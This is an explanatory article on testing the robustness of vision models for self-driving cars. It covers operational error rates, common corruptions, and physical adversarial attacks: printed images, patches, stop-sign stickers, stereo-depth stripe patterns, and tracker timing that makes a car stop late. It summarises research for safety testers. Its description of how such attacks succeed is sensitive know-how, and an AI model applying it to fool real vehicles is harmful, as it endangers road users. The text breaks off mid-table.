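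Training data are often a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each class. Suppose a classifier misses 4% of stop signs and 1% of other signs. Its error rate is 2.5% on a dataset that is half stop signs, but 1.15% on real roads if stop signs make up 5% of the signs there. Reweighting the data corrects this if someone has measured how common stop signs are on real roads.

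The frequency of rare conditions is the hardest part of the profile to estimate. If smoke made up 0.1% of the road images instead of 0.001%, with the difference taken from night, the total would rise from 295 to 788 errors per million. At the lower rate, a developer would need about a million logged images to see ten taken in smoke. Kernel density estimation helps little, because it gives almost no probability to anything unlike the recorded data. Compressing images with an autoencoder may also discard the detail that makes an image unusual. The profile can change after release too, so Dong and colleagues suggest running a detector for sudden changes alongside the estimate.

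They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it cut the robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss of that size may make a system less reliable overall. The same concern applies to their CIFAR-10 network, whose error rate on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. The method rates that network as more reliable only because it assumes such heavy noise in use.

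### Blur, fog, noise and new datasets

A more direct approach is to measure models under both PGD and ordinary disturbances and compare the scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made this practical with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They found that one adversarial defence made predictions considerably steadier under common small changes, even though stronger attacks had already defeated it.

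The benefit of adversarial training depends on how the images are corrupted. Ford and colleagues, who linked errors on noisy images to the distance to the nearest error, found that it improved a CIFAR-10 network's average accuracy on corrupted images but reduced its accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the lowest contrast, the adversarially trained network classified about 55% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for the ordinary network. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint detail, which noise hides, and more on strong differences in brightness, which fog weakens.

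New photographs are a harder test than artificial corruption. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including newly collected test sets. Models that are more accurate on the original test set are usually more accurate on new ones too, so the study measured robustness as a model's accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the old one. For example, if models that score 75% on the old set usually score 63% on the new one, a model that scores 75% and 66% is three points more robust than expected. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to the new photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but it did not close the gap in accuracy between the old and new sets.

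*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows a small comparison in driving. It tested models that combine six camera views into an overhead map of the road. Scores are the percentage overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas, averaged over three severity levels. The PGD budgets were 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Fog | Snow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBEV | 38.9 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
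| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 18.7 | 25.3 | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| LSS | 33.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 7.7 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 16.7 |

Zhuo and colleagues were testing a repair method and did not examine whether one column predicts another. In these figures, PGD is a fairly good predictor. The models' ranking under PGD has a correlation of 0.9 with their rankings in noise and in snow, and 0.7 with their ranking in fog. For the ranking on clean images, the correlations are only 0.3 with noise and snow and 0.1 with fog. SimpleBEV ranks first on clean images but fourth in fog.

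Five models are too few to settle the question, though, and much of the agreement comes from DiffBEV, which is designed to remove noise from its internal features. The prediction can fail badly for a single model. GaussianLSS comes last under PGD, 1.5 points behind LSS, but beats LSS by 14 points in fog. LSS also scores between 8 and 11 under all ten disturbances in the study, from brightening to failed cameras, so its score may not be able to fall much further.

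Theory gives some reason to expect mixed results. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) concludes that the effect of adversarial perturbations on robustness to new data depends on how easily the features separate the classes and how strongly a misleading feature correlates with the label in training. For example, if most training photographs of cows show green fields, a model may learn to recognise the field instead of the cow. Adversarial training could make this worse, because small changes can't easily disguise a large green area. It should help if the misleading feature is a faint watermark, which small changes can disguise.

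Other evaluations test models on both gradient attacks and common corruptions, and report the scores separately. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD and a set of 19 corruptions. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports separate averages for clean images, five corruptions, FGSM and PGD. This separation is sensible, but a single average over corruptions can still hide that a model has improved on noise and worsened on fog. A safety tester should therefore check the results for each corruption the product will encounter.

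### Do tiny changes matter?

Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that tiny changes to an input resemble few real attacks also applies to accidents. They point out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and that the wind sometimes does the same. A car has to cope with a missing sign whatever the cause, and a classifier's robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure whether the car can.

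Defenders of the tests reply that a gradient search exposes faults that other tests miss. The CIFAR-10 figures from Huang and colleagues support this. Near a typical random image, a tester drawing random points would need about a million tries to hit an error that PGD reaches in ten steps. But random variation will also rarely trigger such an error, so the same figures support Gilmer and colleagues.

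The reply is strongest when the rarity of an error gives little protection, as when a product handles billions of inputs, a single error could kill someone, or somebody may choose the inputs. It is also strong when the error reveals a weakness that extends beyond the attack's perturbation budget, such as reliance on a faint texture that rain would obscure. A tester can check for that by photographing the sign in the rain. Robust accuracy is still not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, and the evidence from fog and new photographs suggests that it often predicts that rate poorly.

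### Searching over realistic features

A test can change things a person would name, such as the weather or the colour of a car, instead of individual pixels. Some methods do this by searching the codes of an image generator. The generated images are usually plausible, but the correct label may change during the search. Huang and colleagues found that one such method changed MNIST digits by 0.56 on average, although they considered only changes of up to 0.1 safe for the label. In one supposed error, the method had changed a 7 so that it looked like a 1.

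Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, start from a written requirement. One of theirs is that if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the car must not accelerate. A domain expert lists features that should make no difference, arranged from general to specific, such as the vehicle's type and colour and then particular types and colours. The test then runs in rounds:

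1. Take images for which the model meets the requirement.
2. Have an image-editing model change one feature and leave the rest of the scene alone.
3. Run the model under test on the edited images and keep those that break the requirement.
4. Have a model that handles both images and text describe how each failing image differs from its original, and group similar descriptions.
5. Repeat with the more specific features that turn up most often.

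For each feature, the researchers edited 100 images ten times. Changing the vehicle in front to blue, green or teal made the driving model break the rule about accelerating, and changing it to a truck did so most often. The method found teal, which was not on the expert's list, by comparing the images. In a second case, a model that looks for large rocks on Mars missed them in a dust storm, a condition absent from its data.

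The Mars result also shows how such a search can miss a fault. General instructions to vary the weather produced no failures; they appeared only when Mozumder and colleagues asked for particular kinds of weather. The method has no gradient to follow from a harmless edit to a harmful one, so a person or a model has to specify the right feature. An edit can also change more than it should. If the editor moves the vehicle to another lane, the requirement no longer applies, and an apparent failure doesn't count as one.

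Feature-based tests fit the operational profile much better than pixel changes do, because testers can count from a fleet's logs how often the vehicle in front is blue, but nobody can say how often a given pattern of 150,528 small changes will occur. If the vehicle in front is blue 8% of the time, and the model wrongly accelerates behind 2% of blue vehicles and 0.5% of others, the overall error rate is 0.62%, with about a quarter of the errors occurring behind blue vehicles. Testers would have to measure the 2% on photographs of real blue vehicles, or on edited images checked against such photographs, since the editing model may leave traces that cause errors.

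## Whether the errors survive cameras, printing and real objects

FGSM and PGD change the pixel values in an image file directly. In a product, the image comes from a camera, so a change to a road sign must pass through ink, air, a lens, a sensor and the camera's software before it reaches the classifier. Each stage can weaken a change of a few brightness levels per pixel.

### From the file to the sensor

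A printer can produce only some colours, and it doesn't reproduce even those exactly. If a pattern alternates between brightness levels 100 and 108 and the printer renders both as 104, the pattern is lost before a camera records it. A printed pattern also covers only the object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that digital attacks alter the background too, but an attacker can't alter the scenery behind a real sign.

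Distance weakens a fine pattern because a distant sign covers fewer pixels. Suppose a stop sign photographed from 10 metres is 76 pixels wide, and each pixel is independently changed by plus or minus 8 brightness levels. From 30 metres the sign is about 25 pixels wide, so each camera pixel averages roughly nine of the original ones. The pluses and minuses mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of less than 3 levels. Resizing and lens blur also average neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Viewing the sign at an angle squeezes the pattern and shifts it against the pixel grid, so a change computed for one pixel lands partly on its neighbours.

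Moderate changes in light do less damage to the adversarial pattern. Brightening a photograph raises neighbouring pixels together, which mostly preserves the differences between them. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in software on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 levels. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the errors from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and fewer than 20% of those from the iterative attack targeting the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the errors from iterative attacks.

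A camera's software can also create errors. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) made patterns that fooled a classifier 92% of the time after processing by one automotive image processor, but left results from other processors intact. A test result for one camera may therefore not hold for another, even with the same classifier. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) consider damage to the camera itself. They note that earlier work on camera stickers treated the effect as a change to the image and did not model how a physical imperfection interacts with the scene. A scratch may be invisible in flat light but flare when a headlight hits it, so no fixed pattern of pixel changes can represent it.

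### Photographs of printed adversarial images

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs on an office printer, without trying to make the adversarial changes more likely to survive. They photographed the sheets in ordinary indoor light with a handheld phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and used QR codes in the corners to crop each picture automatically. Then they gave the pictures to Inception v3, the network whose gradients they had used to make the adversarial versions.

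Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen images. The last column gives the share of images that the network still misclassified from the photograph, counting only those it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photographed adversarial prints | Accuracy on photographed clean prints | Errors that survived |
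|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 47.6% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 27.8% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 9.7% |

At a budget of 16, printing and photographing the images reverses the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack succeeded almost every time on the digital files but was the weakest on the photographed prints, while FGSM was almost as effective on the prints as on the files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler changes, which depend on exact pixel values. The last column slightly overstates how many errors survive, because photographing a sheet also caused some errors on clean images.

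The network's confidence in its error on the digital image did not reliably predict whether the error would survive. When the test was limited to images misread with at least 80% confidence, the share still misread after printing and photographing, at a perturbation budget of 16, rose to 94.9% for FGSM but fell to 40.0% for the basic iterative method.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with a different network, a laser printer and six images, five of which the network classified correctly before the attack. After PGD, the network misclassified all six files at every budget from 2 to 16, but it classified two or three of the six prints correctly. The researchers then included the real printer and camera in the attack, computing the loss from a photograph of each print and using BPDA to pass the gradient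 back past the printing step. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero at budgets of 4, 8 and 16.

Printing had therefore protected the network in much the same way as the non-differentiable steps in some broken defences. Small changes that could fool the network after printing did exist, but ordinary PGD had not searched for them. The evidence is thin, though, because zero correct out of six is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 39%. Xu and colleagues also photographed each printout only once, so it's unclear whether the same sheet would fool the network in a second photograph.

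### Averaging over many views

A printed sheet in front of a phone is an easy case. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, recounts an early claim that adversarial examples were no concern for object detection in cars, because the view from a moving car keeps changing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the general form of this objection with expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that testers later used against randomised defences. In its original use, the random draws are simulated views of an object:

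$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\text{loss}\big(\theta,\ t(x'),\ y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[d\big(t(x'),\ t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is one view of the object, such as from the left in dim light, and $T$ is the distribution from which the tester draws these views. The first term is the average loss for the chosen wrong class. The second is the average visible difference $d$ from the original, weighted by $\lambda$.

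Suppose an object has three equally likely views. One change gives the wrong class a probability of 99% head-on but 5% in each of the other two. Another gives it 70% head-on and 60% in each of the others. A search that uses only the head-on view selects the first change. The average losses are about 2.0 for the first and 0.46 for the second, so EOT selects the second, which succeeds in all three views.

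Athalye and colleagues applied expectation over transformation (EOT) to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time. For 200 textures on simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints.

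| Printed object | Read as the chosen wrong class | Other wrong answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, aimed at "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, aimed at "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Changing the viewpoint is therefore not enough to defend a classifier, at least with these objects. But an attack generally needs a larger change to survive more kinds of variation. By Athalye and colleagues' measure of colour difference per pixel, the three-dimensional textures needed roughly a hundred times as much change as the flat photographs. The turtle's 82% success rate also depends on the set of viewpoints, so it doesn't estimate how often the turtle would fool a camera somewhere else.

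### A large change in one place

A patch uses a different kind of budget. Instead of moving every pixel slightly, it changes a small area as much as the search likes and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, $p$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A patch that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 colour photograph replaces about 7,500 of its 150,528 values, and each can take any brightness. If the typical change is 100 levels, the L2 norm is about 8,700, compared with 3,100 for a change of 8 levels everywhere. Broad blocks of strong colour also survive blur and imperfect ink much better than faint noise does.

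In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made patches that work in any scene. When they laid one on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. They warned that defences against small changes may not help against large ones like these. High robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that a model resists patches.

Patches are less dependable against object detectors in the physical world. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 patches in 540 photographs. The patches weakened as the distance grew to 9 metres, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% to 85%, and they also weakened in brighter light. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that many papers present isolated successes, which hide how limited patches are. It proposes a repeatable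 test that shows patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, under controlled laboratory light.

A patch can also hide part of an object simply by covering it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested decals on vehicles seen from above and included ordinary controls of the same size. The controls had a large enough effect to suggest that, in this setting, much of the reported success of attacks on detection comes from applying any object that big. The success rate was 12.1% in simulation, but the physical sample was too small to establish more than that the real rate was below 13.3%, so it could not show whether printing had weakened the decals. A plain sticker of the same size costs little and seems an obvious control for any patch test.

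### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues applied these methods to full-sized road signs. Their search averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated views, because simulation can miss physical effects. They confined the change to the surface of the sign. They attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added.

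They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labeled as the chosen speed limit.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
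| Full-sized poster with a subtle pattern | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers labelled unaltered stop signs correctly in these conditions, so the stickers caused the errors. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the American-sign classifier gave "speed limit 45" a score of 37% and "stop" 31%. The graffiti stickers failed in five viewing positions, four of them at the closest distance. Eykholt and colleagues attribute this to stickers that may not have been exactly where the calculation placed them.

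The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers cropped every sign out of the picture by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With looser, partly random cropping, the average rate at which the classifier gave the chosen speed limit fell to 70% for American signs and 60% for German signs. The rates for wrong answers of any kind, which would matter more to a safety tester, were still 90% and 100%. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a similar figure, close to 80%, for printed signs against a research classifier whose internals were available to the attack. Its signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.

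### Signs and production cars

Results on research classifiers turned out to be poor predictors of results on commercial products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS 2025. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one from Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two public object detectors. On the roof of a parking structure, they drove the cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, three times for each combination.

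The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. They worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack moved from one research model to another. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. One of them used the attack from Eykholt and colleagues, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%.

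Wang and colleagues found one likely reason by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Such a car remembers a sign until it has passed it, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, then

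$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign registers}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each of five moments, it hides a real sign at all five 3.1% of the time and makes a false sign register at least once 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

They also applied the first formula to attacks with full access to research detectors, which is closer to a manufacturer's own open-box test.

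| Hiding attack, with full access | Average success over distances up to 30 metres | Estimated chance that the sign stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The method of Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The first attack was less effective at close range than on average. It hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where a car that retained detections from one frame to the next would have detected the sign.

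These estimates are probably too low because the formula treats successive moments as independent, even though neighbouring frames look alike. They also depend heavily on how long a car needs to register a sign. For an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at every distance, a car covering 30 metres at 25 mph would miss the sign about 75% of the time if it needs one second to register it, and 0.3% of the time if it needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range of times.

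Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, either. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled twice has it. The attacks were made using other models and had to transfer to unknown ones, which may explain much of the shortfall. The cars also moved at 5 mph, so their cameras had about 22 seconds to catch a sign 50 metres ahead, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. And if an attack fails three times in a row in any single combination, its success rate there could still be as high as 63%. The results are good evidence that published stickers rarely hide signs from cars on the market, but much weaker evidence about what a manufacturer would find using its own model's gradients.

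Attacks using false signs have succeeded more often, as expected from the memory effect. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate, over ten passes per scenario, in making two commercial systems display a speed limit or children-crossing warning that was not there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success with altered signs against one commercial car.

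### Stripes that move an obstacle

Stereo cameras can go badly wrong without any gradient search. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software finds each point of the left picture in the right one. The shift between the two, called the disparity, gives the distance. With $f$ for the focal length in pixels, $B$ for the gap between the lenses and $d$ for the disparity,

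$$\text{distance} = \frac{f\,B}{d}$$

Suppose $fB$ is 84, so an obstacle 6 metres away has a disparity of 14 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 7 pixels, a shift of 7 or 21 pixels lines them up just as well as the correct shift of 14. The software may therefore report 12 metres or 4 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar weaknesses in two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera. In one test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of it seem close enough to trigger braking. Sara Rampazzi, who leads the project, says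 in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that such patterns also occur naturally. The article gives the stripes of a fence as an example.

Repeated texture alone does not always fool a neural network that estimates depth. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, digitally inserted a small patch of plain repeated texture into recorded traffic scenes. With the patch 7 metres away, the network estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. Vertical gaps between the repeats raised the estimate to 12.7 metres, and a grid of gaps raised it to 14.1. Xing and colleagues then used gradients to strengthen the pattern, so a gradient search can still be useful once somebody has found the right kind of structure. According to Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*,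 earlier searches relied on impractical set-ups such as altering the two camera views separately, whereas in reality both cameras capture the same object.

A PGD test with a budget of 8 would almost certainly have missed the stripes. Painting black and white stripes on a mid-grey surface changes each pixel by about 127 levels, sixteen times that budget, while the correct distance stays the same. The conventional algorithms pick the best match outright, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. PGD might well find other errors in the neural networks, but a developer could train the networks to avoid those without fixing the problem with the fence. A simpler metamorphic test would expose that problem by putting different textures on an object at a measured distance and checking that the reported distance doesn't change. Rampazzi's group addressed the problem by changing how the software handles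 repeated patterns, instead of just training the networks on more examples of them.

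## Whether a wrong prediction makes the whole system fail

When an altered stop sign, seen through a real camera, causes a detector to give a wrong output, the car may still stop. A driving system combines many frames, and often data from several sensors, to determine whether to brake.

### From detection to braking

As a car approaches a stop sign, the detector looks for the sign in every frame, and a tracker links the detections across frames. The tracker usually confirms a sign only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses. The system may then compare the result with other sensors or a map. The planner chooses where to stop and the controller applies the brakes, which changes what the camera sees next.

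The tracker doesn't delete a confirmed sign after one missed frame or create one after a single false detection. Production cars that keep a sign in memory until they have passed it tolerate more errors, whereas ordinary trackers, according to Wang and colleagues, drop it within about three seconds. A stored map can also help, but it may not show a temporary sign at roadworks or on a school bus, as Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*.

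Errors in position can pass through the whole system and change how a car drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulates cars that share what they sense, with an attacker who can shift another vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre. Shifting a vehicle into the victim car's lane made the victim brake on a clear road. Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the lane kept the victim from braking, and in the worst case the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. Such a small shift can reverse the planner's decision because the decision depends on whether an obstacle is inside the lane.

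Extra sensors do not always prevent the system from failing. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) blurred the camera images of Transfuser, a driving model that also uses lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), but left the lidar readings intact. With every frame blurred, the model's driving score in a simulator fell from 100 to 0.13.

### How many frames have to be wrong

The number of wrong frames needed to make a car stop too late can be calculated under these assumptions:

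- The car travels at a constant 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) until it brakes, and its camera takes 20 frames a second.
- Without errors, the detector finds the sign in every frame from 45 metres onwards.
- The tracker confirms a sign after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. These are settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, listed by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*
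- Braking starts one second after the tracker confirms the sign. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles.
- The road is dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.75, and the car can use all of that grip.
- The car has no map and no other sensor, and the stop line is level with the sign.

Vassilev and colleagues give the stopping distance in metres for a speed of $V$ km/h, a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a friction coefficient of $f$:

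$$s = \frac{V r}{3.6} + \frac{V^2}{250 f}$$

After confirming the sign, the car needs 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres to stop. It covers 0.67 metres per frame, so the camera takes 29 frames between 45 and 25.8 metres from the line. If the detector misses the first 25 frames and finds the sign in the next four, the car stops in time. If it misses the first 26, the car stops about 30 centimetres past the line, and each further miss adds 67 centimetres.

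For a frame rate $F$, a first-sight distance $D$, a speed of $v$ metres per second and a tracker that needs $H$ detections, the smallest number of opening misses that makes the stop late is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{F(D-s)}{v} \right\rfloor - H + 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Speed | Conditions | Stopping distance | Opening misses that make the stop late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Dry, full braking | 19.8 m | 43 (2.15 seconds) |
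| 30 mph | Dry, full braking | 25.8 m | 26 (1.3 seconds) |
| 35 mph | Dry, full braking | 32.6 m | 13 (0.65 seconds) |
| 30 mph | Dry, gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² | 39.9 m | 5 (0.25 seconds) |
| 30 mph | Wet, friction 0.25 | 50.7 m | None: the stop is late even with perfect detection |

Misses that aren't consecutive can also make the car stop late. At 30 mph on a dry road, missing every fourth frame prevents the tracker from ever getting four detections in a row. That takes only seven misses in 29 frames (24%), yet a detector that misses the first 25 frames (86%) still lets the car stop in time. If misses occurred at random at the same 24% rate, the car would stop late only about 1% of the time, so the timing of the misses matters far more than their number.

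If the tracker has already confirmed the sign, it deletes it after six misses in a row, which take 0.3 seconds. If the misses end just as the car reaches its last braking point, the tracker needs four more detections to recover the sign, so the car brakes 2.7 metres late, assuming it waits until the last moment to brake. If the tracker needed 40 misses to delete the sign, the car would travel 26.8 metres before that happened. The attack would then fail, because the last braking point is only 19.2 metres after first sight of the sign.

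### Stop-sign attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether published open-box attacks that hide stop signs from detectors, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, also make a car run the sign. They printed full-sized signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and randomly deleted detections of the stop sign at those rates.

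The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 5% to 71% when tested on the detector alone. None caused a traffic violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best far from the sign, where the car still had time to detect it and brake. For example, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake.

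The 71% was also inflated because the average counted every miss beyond 20 metres as a success for the attack, although that detector never detected even an unaltered sign at that range. An unaltered sign would score 66% by the same measure.

Wang and colleagues then changed how they optimised the attacks in two ways. First, they weighted each sign size by how often it appears in frames from a moving car, whereas earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally. A sign's width in pixels, $w$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the share of frames at each width is proportional to $1/w^2$, and the sign appears small much more often than large. Second, they restricted the search to distances between the braking point and the farthest point where the detector can find a normal sign.

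| Attack and detector | Success at all distances | Success at distances that matter | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

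Averaged over these cases, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. Either change alone achieved only 20 to 28 points. (The 10% figure also needed an extra term in the loss that smooths the pattern.)

The original result of zero violations does not hold across all settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings at 35 mph, the unimproved attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations with hard braking. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and 50% under those of Autoware, another driving system. Unimproved attacks that hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. The simulation may also have understated the danger because it deleted detections independently. Real misses tend to come in bursts, and the tracker deletes a track only after a burst of misses.

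### Small errors that add up

In a closed-loop test, the model's output affects its later inputs, so errors can accumulate. Suppose a model steers a car with 2.8 metres between its axles at 20 km/h, and turns the front wheels half a degree too far left in every frame. If nothing corrects the error, the car drifts 62 centimetres sideways in 20 metres. If the error is instead five degrees but switches between left and right at every frame, 30 times a second, the car moves only about 6 centimetres sideways, even though the mean squared error, a common offline score, is a hundred times higher.

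A good model corrects the drift, but a model trained only to copy human drivers may have had few training images of a car in the wrong place. *LaWanle* (2026) describes such models as compounding their errors once the car is in a situation the recorded driving doesn't cover.

Sahu and colleagues found that the damage can be irregular. They blurred images and also added faint false objects made without access to the driving models. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

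| Frames attacked | Transfuser, budget 4 | Transfuser, budget 8 | Interfuser, budget 4 | Interfuser, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 60 | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Every fourth | 1.1 | 21.6 | 70 | 35 |
| All | 23.4 | 5.4 | 70 | 50 |

At a budget of 4, attacking a quarter of the frames harmed Transfuser much more than attacking all of them. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the timing of a change relative to the scene matters. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because they used a single route, and one extra collision is enough to cut a score from 70 to 42. Interfuser's score usually fell less, probably because it has a safety controller that limits its actions. The controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time on the route when it wasn't attacked.

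### Seventy-two disturbances on a full-size car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared offline and closed-loop results on a real vehicle. They first applied 72 disturbances, such as blur, rain and sensor noise, to recorded data. None came from a gradient search. They then checked whether the car's computers could apply each disturbance fast enough, and added the usable ones to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat.

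The car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. It used either a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands or a lidar system with separate detection and planning. The table shows some of the largest mismatches. For the camera, the offline effect is the mean squared change in steering, averaged over severity levels. For lidar, the offline effect is the share of the original detections that remained.

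| Sensor and disturbance | Offline effect | On the car |
|---|---|---|
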